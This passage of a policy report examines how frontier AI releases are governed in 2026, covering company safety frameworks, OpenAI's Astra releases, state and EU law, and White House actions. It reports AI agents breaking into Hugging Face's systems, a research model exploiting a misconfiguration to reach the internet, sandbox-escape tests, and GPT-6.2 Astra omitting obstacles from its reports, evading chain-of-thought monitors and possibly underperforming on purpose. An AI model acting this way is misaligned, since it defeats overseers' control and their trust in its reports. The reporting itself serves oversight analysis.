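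Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not adopting practices that others already use. The gap is widest on governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Companies could close this gap without a scientific breakthrough, since banks and airlines have long had risk officers and auditors.

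*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described the role in detail. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks also left it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto, and used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as important as a pause in development. OpenAI's sign-off chain is unusually explicit by comparison, though it gives the advisers no veto.

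The low scores on risk tolerance, all below 25%, also matter for the sign-off chain, because an advisory group that has to decide whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk has no numerical threshold to apply. Two groups could read the same evidence, reach opposite conclusions and both comply with the framework, and an outsider could not show that either was wrong.

The study has limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. They scored what companies have written down, so a score can understate or overstate how well a company manages risk in practice. They checked whether a commitment existed more than how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement. The criteria come from a risk management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study, so the scores partly measure how closely companies agree with SaferAI. The results also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.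 Even so, readers can easily check the finding about vague authority against the documents, and it does not depend on the exact percentages.

### Astra reaches the top level

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, was not involved, but on 7 August the company concluded that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its framework.

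The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards suitable for a Critical model. The 2025 text contains such standards only for High models. OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached Critical but was still rewriting it in August, and much of what it was rewriting dated back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

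OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. It continued smaller-scale training and some Astra work that met its new security standards, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported.

The company also expanded its monitoring with automated systems that inspect the model's activity as it works and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, and said the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays.

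On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run. Four days later it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In OpenAI's tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of a hardened operating system.

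In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers and account monitoring might catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also set traps, based on the Hugging Face break-in, to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

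OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, and other paying customers were to follow. People on the free tier or the cheapest plan got no access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through a trusted access programme called Daybreak Blue.

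On a strict reading, OpenAI broke its own framework, which required it to stop development completely until it had written its Critical standards. OpenAI could answer that a halt applies only once a model has definitely reached the Critical level, or that the controls it introduced in August were the missing standards. The first answer seems inconsistent with its other framework, which describes OpenAI treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. The second may well be right, but it would mean that OpenAI wrote the standards when it already had a model to judge by them. The August measures were burdensome and seem to have been more than a formality, but the framework did little to determine their details because it had left the hardest case to be worked out later.

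### The version OpenAI held back

OpenAI said in late September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Nearly two months later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

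| Model | Decision | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Released, with advanced hacking abilities limited to a few testers | Its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm sufficiently |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Held back | It fell short on keeping to its authorised task and on reporting its work |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Released, with tighter access to versions that refuse less | It has the strongest safeguards OpenAI has yet applied |

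OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in September, after a separate event in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, some of which let them reach the live internet, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October with internet access cut off.

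Between the two versions, OpenAI made its training systems harder to escape from, monitored more of its models' activity, and required more evidence of good behaviour during training. It also planned to give the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to a smaller, separately approved group called Daybreak Red at launch.

The changes to the model are much harder to identify. OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, with each major release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI blogger thezvi quotes the safety overview from GPT-6.2 Astra's card, which compares the model with GPT-6 Astra and not with the version OpenAI had withheld. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

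That last result is awkward, because poor reporting to users was one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The older model may have been far worse on both faults, but the overview doesn't compare the two models on them, so outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that the reporting problem is now small enough.

OpenAI also found that resistance to jailbreaks had declined, and adjusted the model's refusals in response. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. Monitoring is one of the main protections OpenAI relies on for release, so this weakens the case for releasing the model. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these results.

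The blogger thezvi suspects that the model underperformed on some biological tests because it detected that it was being tested, though he leaves open whether this was a conscious choice. His evidence is indirect: OpenAI's own tests found little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements and another, SecureBio, found both gains and losses. The evaluators may simply have measured different things. If he is right, the first step of the sign-off chain is unreliable, and everyone further along it is judging a model that looks weaker than it is. Under the 2025 framework, testers are supposed to either overcome such underperformance or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

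GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to customers at the High level for AI self-improvement. The framework defines that level as equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The specific requirement it lists for such a model is stronger security, so reaching the threshold did not prevent the release.

### What the company stands to gain and lose

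The people who make these decisions have strong reasons to release new models. OpenAI advertised token prices for GPT-6.2 Astra that were 20% lower than for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. If a company withholds such a model for a few months, its customers may sign contracts elsewhere.

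Investors add to the pressure. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock market listing until the following year. Bloomberg noted that Anthropic was days away from its own listing. There is no public evidence that the timing influenced OpenAI's decision, and it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra while facing similar competition. But the chief executive who accepts the residual risk is also responsible for raising the money, and the sign-off chain doesn't separate the two jobs.

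But concern for its reputation can also make a company more cautious. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Alabama had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach in August. After these incidents, another could easily hurt OpenAI more than delaying a product would. This incentive for caution is strongest for harms that people would notice quickly and trace back to OpenAI.

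OpenAI's stated mission, to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, can justify either releasing a model or withholding it. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders repair them, so withholding it gives up some safety benefits as well as revenue. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters at Astra's launch that the company had to be willing to "slow down or withhold further scaling" when it lacked confidence in a model's safety.

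Staff can see summaries and raise concerns, but the framework gives them no vote. They can also speak publicly, as employees did in July 2026 in *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about the speed of AI development. A frontier company depends on a small number of researchers whom its rivals would gladly hire, so those researchers' objections can still carry weight. In November, OpenAI began letting four outside research groups examine its models and safeguards from within the company, as it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

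## What does the law leave for companies to decide?

In most cases, the law lets AI companies set their own limit on risk and then holds them to it. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but the developers choose the thresholds. The European Union also starts from the company's own criteria, but its regulator can find them inadequate and restrict the model. After an accident, a court can decide that a company took too little care, even if the company followed its framework.

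### California holds companies to their own frameworks

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to write, publish and follow a framework on ten subjects, such as how they protect their models from theft and review safeguards before a release. The framework must also cover the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to recognise dangerous abilities, but the developer decides where to set them.

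SB 53 does define the harm it is meant to prevent. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
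- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and HSE's disaster criterion both start at 50 deaths, but only HSE's includes a maximum frequency, so SB 53 provides only half of a risk threshold. SB 53 also doesn't forbid a company to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The company only has to assess the risk and publish a summary of the results by the time it releases the model.

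The law partly settles the argument about baselines. Information from a model doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if people can already get it in similar form elsewhere, but "elsewhere" excludes other general-purpose AI models. A company therefore can't leave weapons advice out of its assessment just because a rival's chatbot gives the same advice. This rule covers only information, so a company could still try to use rivals' models as its baseline for, say, automated hacking.

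Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to report a serious incident, misleading the public about catastrophic risk and breaking the company's own framework. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer with full duties. SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a release.

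The duty to follow the framework still matters because it lets the state enforce what was a voluntary policy. But a company can rewrite that policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. SB 53 therefore allows changes like Anthropic's in February, when the company dropped its commitment to pause.

Companies also have a reason to promise less, because it is hard to prove that a company has broken a vague commitment. Suppose one developer writes that it will halt training when a model completes eight of ten hacking tasks, and another writes that it "may consider" a halt if it has serious concerns. The attorney general could easily show that the first developer had broken its commitment, but would struggle to show that the second had.

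OpenAI appears to have breached its *Preparedness Framework* in August, but it uses a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California. A court might therefore first have to decide whether the promise to halt development is part of the framework that the law enforces.

The revenue test also leaves a gap. A start-up that trains a very capable model but earns little must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it does not have to write a framework and therefore does not have to set thresholds. The legislature acknowledged that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then have to pass another law.

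In September 2026 California added SB 813, which creates a system for approving AI auditors. A state agency has until the start of 2028 to publish the criteria auditors must meet. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these auditors to release a model.

An early version of the law would have protected companies from civil lawsuits over harm from a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The final law has no such immunity, and an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm.

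### New York dropped its ban on unreasonable risk

The original version of New York's RAISE Act went much further by prohibiting a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended version she signed in March 2026 contains no such ban, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Lawmakers also removed the requirement for a yearly independent audit and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

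The original ban set no numerical limit on probability either. But it would have let the attorney general argue that a release was unreasonably risky even if the company had followed its own framework, and a judge would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. The attorney general can't make that argument under the amended act.

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which applies from January 2027, leaves the thresholds to the developer, as California's law does. It is stricter than California's law in some other ways. Developers must describe their approach "in detail" and report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme. The office can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements, but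 nothing in the act clearly allows it to set a limit on risk.

Before a large developer can build, release or run a frontier model in New York, it has to file a disclosure statement with a state office and pay a share of that office's costs. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, but it can't use the statement to keep a dangerous model off the market, as it might by refusing a licence.

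### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, with the same definition of catastrophic risk as California and the same maximum penalties as New York. It also requires the yearly independent audit that New York had dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) says Illinois is the first state to require such an audit. The law takes effect in January 2027, but developers don't need a framework or an audit until 2028.

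The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied, where it has departed from the requirements and how good its internal controls are, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The company pays for the audit but can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company has to publish the report, with any necessary redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

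An audit could be quite useful because outsiders currently have to trust a company's account of its own sign-off process. An auditor could check, for example, whether the safety advisers reviewed a model before its release. But the auditor mainly compares what the company did with what it had promised, so a company with a very permissive risk threshold could get an excellent report. The auditor can recommend better procedures but can't replace the threshold or delay a release.

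Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers offer their models across the country. That standard mainly requires disclosure. No state regulator could have used these laws to do what the US Commerce Department did to Claude Fable 5 in June.

### The European Commission can overrule a company

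The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three states, and the European Commission can designate others. Article 55 requires their developers to test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering, but it doesn't set an acceptable level of systemic risk.

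The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out a procedure that companies making general-purpose AI (GPAI) can use to choose a tolerable level of risk. The Code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign the Code must assess at least four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each danger, the company writes criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

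The criteria are usually measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The company explains how it will use the tiers and why they keep the risk acceptable. It also leaves a safety margin in case its tests miss something or its safeguards work less well than expected. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it cannot proceed until it has reduced the risk.

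For example, a company might set three tiers for hacking. A model in the first tier helps beginners, one in the second finds new flaws, and one in the third breaks into well-defended systems without help. If a new model is in the second tier but close to the third, the company might decide that the safety margin is too small and offer the model only to vetted users. A competitor with more lenient tiers could release a similar model to everyone. Both might claim to have followed the procedure, although the competitor would have to justify its tiers.

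The Code also requires tests by independent outside evaluators. A company can skip these only if it shows that its model is about as safe as one that already complies, or can't find a qualified evaluator. Companies must also give the Commission's AI Office their framework and a report on the model.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by demanding information, access to models or recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Articles 92 and 93 of the Act let it evaluate a model itself and ask for more safeguards if that evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

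A company that refuses risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

The EU is therefore an exception to the claim that the law leaves the threshold to the company. A developer proposes the threshold, and the Commission can reject it. But the Commission has no numerical threshold of its own, so it would have to explain why the company's criteria were inadequate. If it imposed a fine, the company could challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

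A developer also doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. Like OpenAI's board, the Commission would mostly act after a release, which is too late for an open-weight model. Its enforcement powers are very new, so it is hard to predict how readily it would use them against a major developer.

### What a court could decide after an accident

None of the state laws lets an injured member of the public sue a company just for breaking its framework. But California and New York expressly preserve other legal claims, most obviously negligence. To prove negligence, the injured person would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused the harm.

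A company can follow common practice and still fail to take reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat that sailed without a working radio receiver. Many tugs did the same, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same reasoning, AI companies that use the same weak safeguard could all be negligent.

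Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that opinion, later put the idea into a formula. A party is negligent if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it should prevent. In symbols, this is B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss.

The hypothetical model from the first section added a 1-in-2,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. If a court valued each death at $10 million, L would be $100 billion and P × L would be $50 million a year. A company would look negligent if it left out a $30 million safeguard that would have removed this risk, but not if the safeguard cost $80 million. Courts rarely calculate this explicitly, and they would have as much trouble estimating P as everyone else.

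A court would probably also look at published standards and the company's framework. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary standards, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, can carry legal weight in this way. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier models and address narrower systems, so they may be a poor guide to reasonable care with a model like Astra. This also weakens the state laws, which require developers to explain how they incorporate such standards.

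Negligence law can apply to harms that the state laws don't cover, such as a single death, but it is less useful against the catastrophes they do cover. A hacker or terrorist who misuses a model is also to blame, and the RAISE Act preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. Kierans and colleagues suggest following the nuclear industry, where an operator with inadequate security can remain liable for harm that outsiders cause. Even then, the damage might far exceed what the company could pay. The prospect of a lawsuit can make a company more careful before a release, but a court rules only after people have been hurt.

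In Europe, the EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, so claims based on fault depend largely on national law.

### What would change if federal law overrode the states

In March 2026, the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. Cooley noted that the California and New York laws would remain in force unless Congress or the courts acted. A president can't normally cancel a state statute by executive order, but the federal government can pressure states in other ways. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* mentions Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding.

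SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law that pre-empts it. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so such a contract could sometimes override part of the state's rules without a new act of Congress.

If Congress overrode the state laws, the effect would depend on what replaced them. If nothing did, American developers could still publish frameworks, but no state attorney general could use the state laws to make developers follow them. The EU's rules would still apply to models on the European market. If Congress instead set a risk threshold, or gave an agency the power to approve releases, companies would lose much of the freedom the states have left them.

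An override could also affect negligence claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of a medical device blocked many state-law claims about its safety. If Congress did something similar for AI models, a federal agency's approval could protect a developer from lawsuits even if the agency had misjudged the risk. A law that overrode only the states' framework rules would still allow those lawsuits.

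California and New York let a developer report serious incidents under an equivalent federal scheme if the state has approved it. Illinois does too, but the federal scheme must also require independent audits at least as rigorous as those Illinois requires.

### The regimes compared

The table covers the state laws as they will apply once all their duties are in force. "Stop a release" means stopping it because of the danger the model poses.

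| Regime | Who defines unacceptable risk? | Who checks? | Who can stop a release? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The company proposes criteria, and the Commission can reject them | The AI Office and, under the Code, outside evaluators | The Commission can seek a restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
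| California SB 53 | The company | A state emergency office receives reports, and the attorney general enforces the law | Only the company | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | Nobody, since it only creates a system for approving auditors | An approved auditor, if the company hires one | Only the company | None for going without an audit |
| New York RAISE Act | The company | An office in the Department of Financial Services and the attorney general | Only the company | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
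| Illinois SB 315 | The company | A yearly independent auditor, the state emergency agency and the attorney general | Only the company | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US negligence law | A judge or jury, after the harm | The court, using evidence from both sides | Usually nobody, because the case follows the harm | Compensation, which depends on the harm |

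## How does the US government influence a release?

No federal law requires an AI company to get permission before it releases a model. But in June 2026, OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 from most of its customers at the White House's request, and released it widely only after further government tests. The government had forced Claude Fable 5 offline two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to take the request seriously.

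### What the June order asks for

The government's role in releases began with testing. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to their models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department made testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Sources at leading companies told Axios they were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures. The agreements let CAISI test models for dangerous abilities but do not let it block a release.

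The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to set up a fuller process with four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, decides whether a model passes the threshold. If it does, it becomes a "covered frontier model."
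3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners.

The order doesn't limit how long a model stays with the trusted partners, so a company that follows every step might wait much longer than 30 days before selling the model to everyone.

Trump had withdrawn an earlier version over concerns that it would make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that this draft gave the government 90 days of access and that some industry officials wanted 14 days. The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the agencies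 must consult.

The order's section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. It does not ban licensing either, and a separate clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Commerce used one of those powers ten days after the order, when it required a licence for foreigners' access to Fable 5.

The order doesn't penalize companies that ignore the process. But *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns that they may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity resources early or becoming trusted partners. Kessler's warning to Congress in July gave companies a more direct reason to take part.

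### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month by then. According to Axios, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

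On 24 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also discussed the model on a call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, describes the call as a warning not to proceed without sign-off from more agencies. OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials.

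The limited release began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Altman had told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer," as Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), said only that the company had shared its partners' participation with the government. It didn't explain how officials judged a customer. OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

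OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI still accepted the limit as the best route to a wider release within weeks.

OpenAI's own framework did not require government approval of customers. The company judged Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, to be below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI cited uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for releasing it in phases. But a source told CNN that both the company and the administration considered Sol "on par" with Mythos, and Axios' source gave that as the government's reason for intervening. Mythos had become an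 informal capability threshold, though officials had not published a test for whether a model had reached it.

CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). That night OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July. A White House official disputed that the government had approved anything, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

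Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). He did not say what the changes were, so outsiders can't judge whether the talks made the model safer.

As the White House official said, the June order required no permission, but OpenAI still limited customer access, made changes and waited 13 days between the preview and the general release, much as it would have under a licensing system. A formal system might have served the company better in one respect, because an agency that refuses a licence usually has to give reasons, which the applicant can challenge. OpenAI received only a request, and the White House denied that there had been any decision.

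### Did officials take over the choice of customers?

A week after the general release, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration would go further and dictate which companies and institutions could use new frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the members of their own trusted access programmes.

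One source connected the change to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the administration had launched that week to work with private companies to find and fix software flaws. The source said the clearinghouse would also put the White House in charge of approving who gets new models. The White House again denied that it approved releases and said companies' dealings with government experts were voluntary.

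Under the June order, a clearinghouse only coordinates finding and fixing flaws, and developers and officials choose trusted partners together. If CNBC's sources were right, the administration was claiming more control than the order describes. Their account is plausible after GPT-5.6, but the sources were anonymous, and Quartz (2026) relied on CNBC's reporting, so it is not independent confirmation.

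The choice of customers matters commercially as well as for safety. A security firm that gets a model weeks before its competitors can find flaws that they miss and take their clients, so it is hard to approve customers one at a time without favoring some firms over others. In May Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had written that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" in AI and cybersecurity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026).

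### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but did not plan to publish it. On 4 August officials went over the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Companies that were not invited did not learn what was in it. The order requires secrecy for the hacking test but not for the framework. However, an official said the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" everything that was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

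Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gave the fullest account of the framework's contents, based on interviews with people briefed by officials or companies. The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Officials from several offices review the models, and they encouraged companies to submit ones that were nearly ready for release. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.

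The framework also limits employees' access to the models during those 30 days, but Axios did not specify whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took them to be the developer's own staff. If so, the government would be restricting internal use of a model, which most earlier proposals had neglected, as well as its release. The rule might instead apply only to people handling the government's copy, since the June order calls for protection against insiders who might leak or steal a model.

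Open-weight models are outside the framework, so a developer could avoid a review by publishing its model's weights. But smaller developers of open models told Nolan they were worried that customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

People with very different views on regulation objected to the White House keeping its AI model evaluation framework secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the free-market think tank R Street called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime." Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules," as quoted in Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation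 framework*.

Forlini also reported that Google had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July. This and the GPT-5.6 review both happened before the framework was complete, so neither shows how the finished process works. For later models, outsiders depend on what companies and officials choose to disclose about a review. Because outsiders haven't seen the framework document, they can't check a company's claim that it complied.

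### The September accord

The White House turned to companies' internal controls on 29 September, when Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains the agreement's four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then makes its own assessment, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

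The accord is broader than the June order because it covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. But none of its four layers involves a government official, and it does not set a level of risk at which a company must hold a model back. It also leaves the choice of auditor and test methods open, as Kumari pointed out in *US AI accord*, so two companies could both keep their promise even if one hired a more lenient auditor than the other.

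On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies.

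Members of the Force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

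The companies can therefore hire their auditors a month before they need any minimum standards for the auditors to apply.

Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it includes no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. If a company misses a deadline or ignores its auditor, the government can't use the accord to fine it or stop a release. Officials also can't use the June order to make a company submit a model or wait 30 days. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat a broken public promise as deception, but the case would be about whether the company misled customers, not whether the model was too dangerous.

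Earlier voluntary commitments did not hold up well when the government changed. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that, of the sixteen companies that had made safety commitments to the Biden administration, only a handful publicly said they would keep them when reporters asked after the 2024 election. The new accord at least acknowledges that turning its steps into law later may make sense.

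### Why officials disagree

Companies deal with several offices that have different jobs and can make separate demands.

| Office | Part in releases |
|---|---|
| National Security Agency | Its director decides which models are covered frontier models |
| White House cyber and science offices | Requested the limited release of GPT-5.6 |
| Commerce Department | Tests models through CAISI and can impose export controls |
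| Treasury Department | Leads the clearinghouse for software flaws, and its secretary took part in the GPT-5.6 talks |
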